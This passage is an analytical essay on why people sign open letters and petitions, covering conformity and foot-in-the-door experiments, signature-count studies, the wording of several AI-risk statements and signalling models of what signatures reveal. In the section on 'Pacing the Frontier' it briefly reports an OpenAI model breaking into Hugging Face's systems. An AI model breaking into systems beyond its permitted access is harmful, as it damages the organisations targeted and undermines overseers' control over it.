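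Blake and Mouton's review gives the direction of these effects but no percentages, so it does not show whether they were large. Rosenbaum found the same pattern when asking for volunteers, and Freed, Chandler, Mouton and Blake found it using signs, in three degrees of strictness, that forbade students to enter a classroom building. But Blake worked on several of the studies in the review, so their findings are less independent than they look.

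Helson, Blake and Mouton returned to the subject in 1958 with *Petition-Signing as Adjustment to Situational and Personal Factors*. Political scientists later cited this paper and the 1956 one as evidence that people can sign a petition without being very committed to its purpose.

*Racial Attitudes and the Action of Negro- and White-Background Figures* (Himelstein and Moore, 1963) more directly compared the influence of the situation with that of a person's own attitudes. Students in a laboratory watched another student, who was secretly working for the researchers, sign a petition or refuse. The student they watched was black for half of them and white for the other half. The students' racial attitudes did not seem to play a strong role, and the situation generally mattered more than personal factors.

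The researchers chose the petitions used in these experiments. In *Petition-Signing in the 1968 Election*, Wilcox and Weinberg (1971) studied a real petition to put George Wallace on the presidential ballot. Wallace's supporters had collected signatures easily, which some news media took as a sign of broad enthusiasm for him. In October 1968, Wilcox and Weinberg sent questionnaires to 500 signatories in a western American city and to 1,500 registered voters. They received replies from 200 signatories and 609 voters.

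Wallace was more popular among the signatories than among voters in general, but the signatories still preferred Richard Nixon, with Wallace second. This may be because Wallace's supporters had given up on him by October, since only 7% of signatories thought he would win. Wilcox and Weinberg therefore also asked who would have made the best president if the race had not narrowed to three candidates. The answers gave little support to the idea that most signatories secretly preferred Wallace.

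The Wallace petition was only for a place on the ballot, and a Nixon supporter could sign it out of fairness or to get rid of a canvasser. The survey doesn't separate these motives, but it does show that a signature can be sincere agreement to a narrow request and still mislead anyone who reads it as support for the larger cause.

Psychologists make a related distinction between conversion, in which people who go along with a group still hold its view when they are alone again, and conformity, in which they return to their old view. Dittes and Kelley gave members of a discussion group false reports of how much the others liked them and wanted them to stay. Members who believed that the group barely accepted them agreed with it most in public and least in private. A newcomer to a research field who feels barely accepted might sometimes sign a colleague's letter despite private doubts, although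 the experiment involved no letters.

### Small requests before large ones

Psychologists have also studied whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a large one. Starting with a small request for this purpose is called the foot-in-the-door technique, and the best-known evidence for it is Freedman and Fraser's *Compliance without Pressure* (1966), which describes two experiments in Palo Alto, California.

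In the first experiment, a caller rang 156 women from the telephone directory. He asked some of them to answer a short survey about household soaps, and surveyed those who agreed. He made the same request to others but, after they agreed, said he was only lining up respondents. He told a third group about the organisation and its survey without asking them for anything. Three days later, a caller asked all of these women, and a fourth group who had not been called before, to let five or six men spend two hours in their homes listing their household products.

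| First call | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey, no request | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

In the second experiment, researchers asked each person at home either to sign a petition to the state's US senators or to display a three-inch sign. The petition or sign was about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers asked the same people to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign that would hide much of the front of their house.

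Fewer than 20% of people with no earlier request agreed to display the huge sign, compared with 76% of those who had been asked to display the small driving sign and 47% of those in the other three groups, which included both petitions. Being asked to sign a petition about California's beauty was therefore enough to make people more willing to promote safe driving when someone else asked.

Textbooks usually explain such results by saying that people who do a small favour come to see themselves as the sort of person who helps. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the paper by a psychology teacher, points out a problem with this explanation. Freedman and Fraser counted everyone who had received the small request, including those who turned it down, and did not report how many people in the sign experiment agreed to it. The experiment therefore shows that an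 earlier request raises later agreement, but not that the increase depends on saying yes to the earlier request.

The telephone experiment is more helpful here because about two thirds of the women agreed to the first request, and none of those who refused it later agreed to the visit. Some people are more obliging than others, so this does not prove that agreeing changed anybody. Counting all the women, including those who refused the first request, was fairer than comparing only the obliging ones with a group that includes everyone.

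In the experiment with signs, the petition was the small first request, so the result offers little evidence about how to get people to sign an open letter and more about what signatories may do afterwards. They may be more willing to agree to an interview, a donation or a second signature. The signature would be the larger request only if a smaller one came first, such as a request to comment on a draft or attend a meeting. The technique may also be less effective now than in 1966. Macmillan Learning doubts that any woman today would let a group of strange men search her home because of a phone call.

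### Seeing how many have signed

Most online petitions display a running total of signatures. Margetts and colleagues tested whether seeing this total makes people more likely to sign, using six real causes: human rights in Tibet, cluster bombs, commercial whaling, Darfur, climate change and fair trade.

In a first laboratory test with 47 people, those who could see the number of signatures signed 63% of the petitions, against 54% for those who could not, but with so few people the difference could easily have been chance. Seeing the number made a clear difference for only one petition, the only one with more than a million signatures.

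In the main experiment, 668 people took part online for a small payment. A control group of 173 saw the petitions without signature counts. The other 495 saw two petitions with fewer than 100 signatures, two with between 100 and a million, and two with more than a million. The counts all came from real petitions on the same causes. For each petition, participants could express their willingness to sign by entering their name, email and postal address, and could give 20 pence of their payment to the cause.

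| Signatures shown | Share of petitions signed |
|---|---|
| None shown (control group) | 61.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 60.6% |
| 100 to 1 million | 63.4% |
| More than 1 million | 66.7% |

Only the increase of 5.2 percentage points for petitions with more than a million signatures was statistically significant. Among these, larger totals did not attract more people than smaller ones. When the researchers tested each petition separately, the effect was significant only for climate change and fair trade.

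Whether people already agreed with a cause mattered far more than how many signatures they saw. Participants had said before the experiment whether they agreed with each cause. The regression coefficients that Margetts and colleagues report imply that people who agreed signed about 68% of the time when they saw no signature count, and about 73% of the time when they saw more than a million signatures. For people who had not said they agreed, the corresponding rates are about 24% and 30%.

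Participants signed 63% of the petitions overall but donated to only 40%, and the number of other signatories had no significant effect on donations. As the requests went on, participants became less willing to donate but no less willing to sign. Signing seems to take so little effort that six requests in a row do not tire people. Time's essay had suggested four decades earlier that signing may have become "too automatic".

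The researchers considered several reasons why a large total might persuade people to sign. People may be more willing to contribute when others do, or feel pressure to join in. They may also take a large total as a sign that the petition has a chance, or simply adopt what looks like the majority view. If people were only following the majority, the effect should have grown stronger as the numbers rose past a million, but it did not. The results fit better with the idea of a threshold, which the economist Thomas Schelling developed in the 1970s. In his account, each person joins once enough others have, and "enough" varies from person to person.

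It isn't clear why the threshold should be a million, though the researchers suggest that it may just be a large and memorable number. None of the AI statements of 2023 to 2026 has come near it. Even the superintelligence statement, which has the most signatures, would fall in the middle group, where the experiment found no reliable effect. If the length of the list persuaded anyone to sign the pause letter when it had about a thousand names, it must have done so through something other than this threshold effect.

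### Experts who hear from colleagues

None of these experiments involved experts approached through people they knew. The participants were mostly students, householders and paid volunteers, and the petitions carried little risk for them. Some of these differences should make experts harder to influence, and others easier.

Blake and Mouton report that specialists resist pressure to conform better than novices do on material they know. People also conform less on questions of fact than on social attitudes, and less when they can check the answer themselves. A machine-learning researcher can therefore resist pressure more easily on a sentence about how a model works than on the rest of a typical letter. Nobody can look up whether governments could enforce a moratorium or whether AI will soon threaten civilisation, and the experiments suggest that people rely on one another more on such uncertain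 questions.

The setting also protects experts. A student in the 1956 experiment had to answer on the spot, in front of the person asking. A professor who receives an email can read the letter twice, wait a week or never reply, usually without anyone else knowing. But a signature will stay on a public website for years, which gives the professor more reason to think before signing.

The identity of the person who asks probably has the opposite effect. One of the most consistent findings in the studies that Blake and Mouton reviewed was that people followed high-status individuals more than others. Members of close-knit groups also yielded more. The evidence on acquaintances is weaker. Several studies found that people yielded more to acquaintances than to strangers. Another found no effect of how long people had known each other, but it only varied this from one hour to three, so it is poor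 evidence about colleagues who have written papers together for ten years.

Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius found a similar effect in hotels. Guests who were told that 75% of other guests reused their towels were 26% more likely to reuse theirs than guests who saw only an environmental message. The difference was even greater when the message was about earlier guests in the same room, although that is a very weak connection. Two hundred signatures from other economists may therefore persuade an economist more than a hundred thousand from strangers.

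A researcher who sees three respected colleagues among an open letter's signatories may feel most of the pressure to sign that the list can exert, and one respected colleague who openly refuses may remove much of it. This is a guess based on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. The pressure to agree grew as the number of others rose from one to three, but hardly at all beyond that, and it fell sharply if just one of them gave the right answer. The analogy is uncertain because Asch's subjects were judging something they could see.

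Experts also have better reasons than passers-by to care who else has signed. Gary Marcus could conclude from the well-known names already on the pause letter that it would get attention, which raises the value of everyone's signature. He could also expect less ridicule and some welcome collaborators. In the model, these names increase the probability of success, reduce the harm to his reputation and add a social benefit. Only the social benefit resembles the conformity that Blake and Mouton studied. Signing because a list has become influential is a sensible response to new information.

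Signatories' explanations can't separate these effects, because people judge poorly how much others influence them and don't like to admit following a crowd. An organiser could quite easily measure at least the combined effect by leaving the existing names out of a random half of the invitations and comparing how many people sign in each group.

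## How drafters word a statement to win more signatures

The first people an organiser approaches see few other names on the letter, so the text has to persuade them. Organisers who want a long or distinguished list therefore have a reason to leave out anything a likely signatory might refuse to endorse. But nobody can later cite the signatures as support for what was left out.

### The price of a clause

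Suppose an organiser approaches 1,000 AI researchers. Suppose also that 900 of them think advanced AI could be dangerous, 600 of those 900 also want governments to prepare ways of slowing it down, and 200 of those 600 want a slowdown now. If people signed only texts they fully agreed with, a letter that merely warned of danger would get 900 signatures. Adding a request for preparation would cut the list to 600, and adding a demand for an immediate slowdown would cut it to 200. Readers would learn the most from the shortest list, because everyone on it would hold all three views.

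In practice, the loss is smaller because some people sign letters they only partly endorse. If half of the 700 researchers who accept the warning but don't want a slowdown sign the full letter anyway, it gets 550 signatures. The organiser can then announce that 550 researchers have called for a slowdown, although only 200 of them, or 36%, want one.

Drafters can sometimes gain signatures by adding sentences. A qualification or reassurance makes a text easier to accept, and a new demand can attract someone who cares about little else. Drafters have to guess who each change will attract and who it will put off.

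Drafters of AI statements have mostly relied on three techniques. They state a priority without naming a policy, ask for preparation instead of action, and choose words that people with different views can accept.

Total signature counts are a poor test of whether these techniques work. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence has about four times as many signatures as its pause letter, even though a ban on superintelligence is a much stronger demand than a six-month pause. The two campaigns also differed in their famous supporters, timing and publicity. More useful evidence comes from what each text commits people to and how the same people responded to different texts.

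### A priority without a policy

The *Statement on AI Risk* contains no policy. Its only sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". "Mitigating" covers safety research, regulation and treaties, so signatories don't have to say which they want. They accept that there is a risk without committing to a probability or date. The sentence also leaves out how AI might cause extinction, so people who fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can sign alongside people who fear that AI will escape human control.

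The sentence then places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The comparison conveys how serious the drafters think the danger is without ranking the three risks, so someone who considers nuclear war far more likely can still sign.

The drafters left every specific demand out of this short statement but kept the boldest claim, that there is a risk of extinction. None of the other three texts requires signatories to affirm that risk themselves.

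Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about him called *The Infinity Machine*, that he had wanted the statement to include a sentence acknowledging AI's enormous potential benefits. He thought about it for a long time and signed anyway, because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea that there was no risk at all. The extra sentence would probably have lost few signatures, but it would have softened the warning. All three later statements included a similar acknowledgement.

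Two months earlier, Hassabis had refused to sign the pause letter. He thought a six-month moratorium would achieve nothing, since only the signatories would stop and nobody would monitor them. He also argued that a long pause could make matters worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving and many more people would have the means to build powerful AI when it ended. These were all objections to the demand for a pause, which the *Statement on AI Risk* did not contain.

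Hassabis's case is good evidence that wording matters, because the two texts appeared so close together. But his company's interests could also explain his choice, since only the pause letter contained a request that applied to DeepMind.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who does not run an AI company, writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that he made the same choice. He declined to sign the pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but was happy to sign the later one-sentence statement, which did not call for any particular law or action. He was initially glad the pause letter existed but now thinks he was wrong. In his view, critics have used it for years to claim that anyone who worries about advanced AI must have wanted a pause in 2023. If he is right, an unpopular demand in a letter can also harm people who refused to sign.

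### A ban without a method

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the center's own 2023 statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. The *Statement on Superintelligence* is somewhere in between, since it contains a demand but no timetable or method.

The introductory paragraph before the statement opens with the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, which reassures people who don't want to sign something against AI in general. It then says that the race to build superintelligence "has raised concerns", ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security and human extinction. A trade unionist, a civil libertarian, a retired admiral and an AI researcher can each find their own worry on this list. Signing doesn't strictly commit them to any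 of these concerns, because the paragraph only reports that the concerns exist.

The signatories then call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". This is the strongest demand in the four texts, but it concerns a technology that many people thought was years away. Mowshowitz pointed out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence soon, so if they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years.

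The sentence would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The first condition appeals to people who worry mainly about safety, and the second to people who object to a few companies deciding for everyone, even if the technology is safe. The drafters did not say who would impose the prohibition, how much agreement would be enough or who would measure it. As a result, someone who hopes to see superintelligence in ten years and someone who hopes never to see it can both sign.

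Some supporters wanted a broader ban. In the comments on a forum copy of Mowshowitz's post, one signatory argued that the prohibition should also cover AGI, because anyone with a human-level system would only need to add hardware to get a superhuman one. Another commenter also wanted this but replied that there probably wasn't enough consensus yet.

### The dispute over stating a goal first

Dean Ball thought the drafters had avoided the hard part. He had advised the Trump White House on AI and was then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to Mowshowitz, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any version a government could carry out "would not feel nice to sign".

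Ball explained why when he debated Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, published by Shapira. He said a ban would require a law that defines superintelligence. Any definition would probably cover systems that people want, such as one that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics and could out-argue any lawyer, but threatened nobody. In practice, officials might allow the next generation of models and forbid the one after it.

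Researchers can't find out whether such a system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so under a ban, governments would have to authorise some group to do that work. The group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". Ball thought this could be dangerous too, and he doubted that enough countries would cooperate to make a ban work.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already answered some of this online. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander argued that people can usefully say what they want before they know how to get it, and can develop specific plans once they see that many others care. He questioned whether a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that kind of ban would be worse than doing nothing.

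Tegmark compared the statement to the campaign against child labour, saying that people rightly called for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

In the debate, Tegmark also said the law would not have to define superintelligence. He wanted safety standards like those for medicines. A company would have to convince independent experts that its system's benefits outweighed its harms, and the maker of a very powerful system would have to show that people could keep it under control. Ball said this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark agreed. Ball still objected because he expected such a regulator to gain very broad powers, which established industries would use to block competition from AI.

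Alexander and Tegmark are right that campaigners usually state a goal before lawyers define the terms. But their argument suits the *Statement on AI Risk* better than this statement, which calls for a prohibition, because a prohibition is a method rather than a goal. Licensing and prohibition are also different policies, even if strict enough licensing amounts to a temporary ban. Someone who reads only this statement would not guess that its organiser had something like drug approval in mind.

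Nathan Labenz, who signed the statement, accepted much of Ball's criticism when he introduced the debate on his podcast (The Cognitive Revolution, *Superintelligence*). He disliked the idea of a regulator modelled on the one for medicines, and agreed that the statement would be hard to turn into effective policy. He was still glad to have helped show that many well-informed people opposed a race to superintelligence.

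Ball also surprised supporters by objecting to the clause that looked most like a concession, the requirement to prove superintelligence safe before building it. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The requirement concerned him more because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, replied that the drafters had probably meant the clause to make the text more appealing to people like Ball. Mowshowitz read it the same way, and doubted that Ball would have kept quiet about a permanent ban. Mowshowitz may be right, though the safety requirement does raise questions about how it would work that a permanent ban would not.

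### One sentence for economists who disagree

The organisers of *We Must Act Now* needed a text that economists with very different forecasts could sign. Its signatories include Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, notes that Brynjolfsson had found many of Acemoglu's projections about AI and productivity puzzling. Acemoglu had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless".

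Most of the text describes what might happen. AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", which "could" transform the economy and bring both large-scale job losses and big gains in living standards. An economist who gives all this a 10% chance can sign as honestly as one who gives it 90%.

The boldest claim in the "We Must Act Now" statement is that AI could bring a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. DeLong (2026), commenting on economist Noah Smith's essay *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, thought the comparison was misleading because later economic changes had already been bigger. But he found so little in the statement that he wasn't sure he would have refused to sign it.

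The statement uses "must" only near the end, in two demands on economists, officials and the heads of technology companies. The first is to "act now to understand" how very powerful AI would affect the economy. Few economists could oppose that, although DeLong thought the phrase contradicted itself. The second is to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions", which signatories can read as tax incentives or safety rules, depending on whether they trust markets or regulators. Both demands are meant to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society", but it is harder to read "steer" in a way that suits everyone.

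Acemoglu signed a revised version of the statement. He wrote that he had not felt able to sign the initial version, and that he "had a hand in revising it" after the organisers contacted him. He wholeheartedly agreed with the final wording about steering AI, because he had argued for more than a decade that developers should redirect technology to help workers rather than replace them.

Smith (2026) thinks Acemoglu probably got the part about steering added in exchange for his signature. Steering is the main idea of *Power and Progress*, which Acemoglu wrote with Simon Johnson. The guess is plausible, but Acemoglu did not say which words he had changed, and the idea was not his alone. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, Brynjolfsson also wants to "guide AI to complement humans rather than simply imitate them". Acemoglu may only have strengthened a line that was already there.

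The wording was also broad enough for the four organisers to emphasise different things in the announcement. Acemoglu welcomed the statement as a call to "redirect AI". Anton Korinek stressed that societies had decades to adapt to steam and electricity but might have only a few years this time. Ajay Agrawal wanted people to redesign political and economic systems. Tom Cunningham spoke only of a coordinated effort "to bring clarity to a confusing situation", which a research programme could satisfy.

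Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Brynjolfsson on the economics of technology for 15 years, wanted to sign but was put off by the wording that pleased Acemoglu. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, on his Geekway blog, he goes through the statement phrase by phrase. He found the "may" at the start too timid, complained that the drafters had listed risks before benefits, and decided not to sign when he reached the call to build institutions that would steer AI.

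McAfee then edited the text. His version said people would build the capabilities to respond quickly to whatever challenges AI brings, and it left out steering. This would have won McAfee's signature but might well have lost Acemoglu's, because steering was the most important part for him. The organisers could have satisfied both only by removing the subject, not by making the sentence clearer.

Axios attributes the statement's broad support to its being "tight and vague". The political scientist Dave Karpf goes further in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, calling the text "substance-free" and asking what academic economist would disagree with it. This is a fair description of most of the statement, but McAfee and Smith both rejected something in its final words.

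### Preparation instead of action

*Pacing the Frontier* sought signatures from people whose own employers would have to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz calls the letter "masterfully worded" and picks out three decisions. The signatories ask only for preparation, they speak of being able to "pace" development where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "shutdown", and they don't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. People could therefore sign without thinking that the evidence already justified a slowdown or holding any particular view of the danger.

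Mowshowitz places the statement on the "Pareto frontier" between saying more and getting more signatures, meaning that any more explicit text would have lost signatories. This is an informed guess, because he couldn't compare the final version with others that had gone out to the same people.

Nate Soares called the statement progress but disagreed with much of its wording. He praised its warning that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and its admission that society might need to buy time. But he thought the text as a whole seriously understated the danger, and he critiqued it clause by clause. Mowshowitz quoted the critique at length and replied to it.

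| Wording | Soares's complaint | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A better future is "not guaranteed" | Experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and engineers would close a bridge with those odds | This is the sentence that most understates the danger, though he understands why |
| "To realize AI's potential" | The phrase assumes that AI is a good thing needing a little extra care | Too harsh, but "potential upside" would have been better |
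| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of today's security failures, while signatories may mean the end of humanity | The ambiguity is deliberate, and right |
| "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight" | Neither would hold back AI that was rapidly improving itself | Both are necessary, and people can show later that they are not sufficient |
| "Building on work already underway" | The companies are pretending to have the problem under control | The phrase links the request to existing White House policy |
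| "pace" | Evasive | A very strong choice |

The complaint about "emerging risks" matters most because it concerns what the statement leads readers to believe. An OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An official who read about emerging risks that month could easily have thought of this incident and concluded that the companies needed better computer security.

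Some signatories meant much more than that. In the comments attached to *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, told followers, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and promised to fight a permanent pause.

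Soares wanted to replace the list of security measures and oversight with a plain statement that society "may need the option to stop" before automated research runs out of control. Mowshowitz strongly agreed and was sad that the text didn't say this, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Viemccoy's comment supports his view.

Tim Fist, who works on AI policy, noted that the statement does not specify what governments should do to pace AI. Mowshowitz thought specifying this would have been a serious mistake. His defence of the wording depends on what happens next, because somebody will have to tell governments which risks the tools are for. The signatories will then have to argue about the questions the drafters left open, and those who wanted better monitoring may oppose those who wanted a ban.

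### People who refused one text and signed another

Mowshowitz's record is the clearest evidence that wording matters. He turned down the pause letter but signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. He also signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, because he read it as a narrow request. Each time, he judged what the text would commit him to. He was not eligible to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but he endorsed it for a similar reason.

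Even so, events changed his opinions. Before the Hugging Face break-in, he opposed making companies slow down for the sake of it, because he thought it was too early and the available methods were poor. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt work to fix severe problems with its models. A demand he would have rejected in the spring of 2026 might have seemed reasonable to him by August.

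Ball signed *Pacing the Frontier* nine months after he attacked the superintelligence statement. The new wording addressed his earlier objection. He had complained in 2025 about a demand for a ban that nobody knew how to carry out, whereas *Pacing the Frontier* called for the means to carry out a slowdown, with no commitment to use them. Ball said he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

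But by then Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He could not have signed from his old job, however much he liked the text. OpenAI had also endorsed the statement, which removed most of the professional risk of signing it, and the Hugging Face break-in had made the danger less hypothetical. The wording may still have been decisive, since Ball's stated views were consistent in both years, but his new employer, new colleagues or the new evidence could also have made him readier to sign.

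The investor Albert Wenger explains in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, that he had held off from supporting earlier appeals for a pause because he hoped that the companies would make more progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and that society would use the time to prepare. He signed this statement because, over the month before he wrote the post, it became clear to him that AI capabilities had gone far beyond what anyone was ready for.

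Wenger describes the statement as a call for a pause, a word that *Pacing the Frontier* deliberately avoids. He does not say the statement was better worded than the appeals he had passed over. Nothing in his account suggests that a more cautious text would have won his signature earlier, though it might have.

*Pacing the Frontier* offers another way to judge the influence of wording, because employees of different companies had the same text at the same time. Mowshowitz reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures on 28 July 2026 by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

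| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The wording alone cannot explain why Anthropic's employees were five times as likely to sign as Google's. The employee numbers are rough, and the companies may employ different proportions of researchers, who were probably more likely to hear about the statement. Anthropic's staff may also have been more worried to begin with. They also knew that their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the statement after refusing to sign the 2023 pause letter.

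## What a list of signatures tells its readers

A signature looks the same whether the signer believes every sentence of the letter or only wants the issue to get more attention. It still gives readers some evidence of what the signer believes if people who believe the letter are more likely to sign than people who don't. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely they are to sign, which can vary from one claim in the letter to the next.

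### What one signature is worth

The standard way to work this out is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert accepts the strongest claim in a letter, and then finds the expert's name on the list. If B means that the expert accepts the claim and S means that the expert signed, the new probability is:

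P(B given S) = P(S given B) × P(B) ÷ [P(S given B) × P(B) + P(S given not B) × P(not B)]

If 200 of 1,000 experts accept a letter's claim, and they sign with probability 0.6 while the other 800 sign with probability 0.3, the letter gets 120 signatures from believers and 240 from everyone else. Only a third of the signatories accept the claim, so when a reader learns that one of these experts signed, the reader's estimate of the chance that the expert accepts it should rise from 20% to 33%.

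| Claim and letter | Chance that a believer signs | Chance that anyone else signs | Signatures from believers | Signatures from others | Reader's belief after seeing a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest claim, many partial endorsers | 0.6 | 0.3 | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Strongest claim, mostly full endorsers | 0.4 | 0.02 | 80 | 16 | 83% |
| The minimum that nearly all signatories share | 0.5 | 0.01 | 100 | 8 | 93% |

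Each row describes a separate case, and all three start from 20% to make them comparable. In practice, a reader would usually start more confident that an expert accepts a modest claim. How much a signature should change the reader's estimate depends mostly on the ratio between the two probabilities. In the last row, half the believers never sign, but a signature is still strong evidence because hardly anyone else signs.

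A list of signatures is good evidence of the views its signatories share, but weak evidence that they endorse any particular claim in the text. The pause letter seems to resemble the first row for its most dramatic claims and the last row for its mildest. All the early signatories who answered the two MIT students thought AI companies were moving too fast, but a large majority of those interviewed did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes the letter describes. A journalist who reported that these people feared the end of civilisation would have been wrong about most of them.

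Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real letter, so two careful readers can guess differently and draw different conclusions from the same signature.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists study such inferences with signalling games, in which a sender who knows something chooses a signal, and a receiver who doesn't know it sees the signal and decides what to do. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the main results. The receiver learns everything the sender knows if senders with different information always choose different signals, and learns nothing if they all choose the same one. Readers therefore learn little from the signatures on a letter that everyone in a field would happily sign, however distinguished the signatories.

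Cheap talk is the technical term for messages that affect the sender only through the receiver's response. Sobel points out that it can always fail completely. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to choose them carefully, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. This can happen even when both want the same thing. Cheap talk is also useless when every sender wants the same response. For example, if employers believed applicants who said they were brilliant, all applicants would say so.

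*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies communication between people whose interests partly overlap. In the model, a single sender knows a fact, can say anything without penalty, and would like a somewhat different response from the one the receiver would choose. The sender then reveals only a range in which the fact lies. The closer their interests, the more informative the messages can be.

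For example, suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, and officials think every value is equally likely. Officials want their response to match the danger, while a researcher who knows the number wants the response to be 0.1 stronger. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. If officials trusted exact figures, the researcher would inflate them, so officials can't trust exact figures. They can trust a choice between two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Officials respond to each with the middle of the range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A researcher who knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so gains nothing by misreporting.

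If the researcher wanted a response only 0.05 stronger, three messages could be credible. If the difference were 0.25 or more, none would be. An open letter offers a similar choice between two messages, since people either sign or don't. That choice is imprecise, but officials might not believe a more precise estimate from someone known to want strong regulation.

Costs can make a signal more believable. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) assumed that employers cannot observe ability when they hire, and that education costs able people less, counting effort and other psychic costs as well as money. In his example, less able workers are worth 1 to an employer and more able workers are worth 2, and a unit of education costs them 1 and 0.5 respectively. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education raises anyone's pay by 1,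 but it costs the less able 1.5 and the more able 0.75, so only the more able get it. Employers can then tell perfectly from education who is more able, although in this example it teaches nobody anything useful.

Spence concluded that a signal can separate applicants only if it is easier for able applicants to acquire. Signing a letter takes everyone the same few minutes, so the effort doesn't separate those who believe its claims from those who don't. Signing should mainly bother people who think a claim in the letter is false, but partial endorsement is common enough to suggest that many of them feel little discomfort.

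Employees who annoy their employer by signing run much the same risk whatever they believe. This risk can still make their signatures more informative, because it will first deter people who only partly agree with the letter. Someone who thinks AI threatens humanity has more to gain from a successful letter than someone who thinks the threat is exaggerated. In Spence's job market, by contrast, all applicants value a higher wage equally.

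### When many people sign

A political leader who sees a large protest has to work out how many of the protesters would have turned up anyway. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993), people are self-interested, each has some private information about a policy, and each gives something up by taking part. The leader observes how many people take part.

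Some people with extreme views take part regardless of what they know, because they want to influence the leader. Other extremists stay at home and hope the leader makes an uninformed decision that suits them. Moderates who are nearly indifferent also stay at home, since the outcome isn't worth the trouble. The leader learns only from moderates who care enough to act and whose decision depends on what they know. The leader therefore subtracts the extremists from the turnout to estimate how many of these moderates took part, and changes the policy if the estimate is high enough.

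Suppose a minister expects 300 committed campaigners to sign any letter that criticises AI companies, and will act if at least 400 other people sign. The minister would act on a letter with 800 names but not on one with 650.

Readers learn much less from a signature when the person has signed every earlier warning about AI. The OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy is an especially informative signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, viemccoy calls it the first letter of this sort to seem "meaningfully reasonable".

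*Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) models citizens who each hold some useful information and can reveal it by signing petitions or protesting, and a policymaker who is free to ignore them. If each citizen's information is too imprecise, the policymaker cannot learn what the citizens collectively know, however many of them there are, even if they and the policymaker want nearly the same thing. If the information is precise enough and their disagreement with the policymaker is small enough, a petition can reveal everything the citizens know as their number grows. Where these conditions fail, social media may still make this possible.

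A million signatures can fail to convey what a million people know. *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) explains why by comparing petitions with elections. Election rules set how many votes are enough, but a policymaker who receives a petition can't make a binding promise to act at a certain number, so the signatures have to be persuasive.

Suppose a citizen favours a change but has seen some evidence against it. Their signature affects the decision only if the support from other signatories falls just short of convincing a reluctant policymaker. But that much support would be more than enough to convince the citizen, who is less reluctant. The citizen therefore ignores the contrary evidence and signs. If everyone reasons like this, signatures no longer depend on what people know, and the policymaker is right to disregard them.

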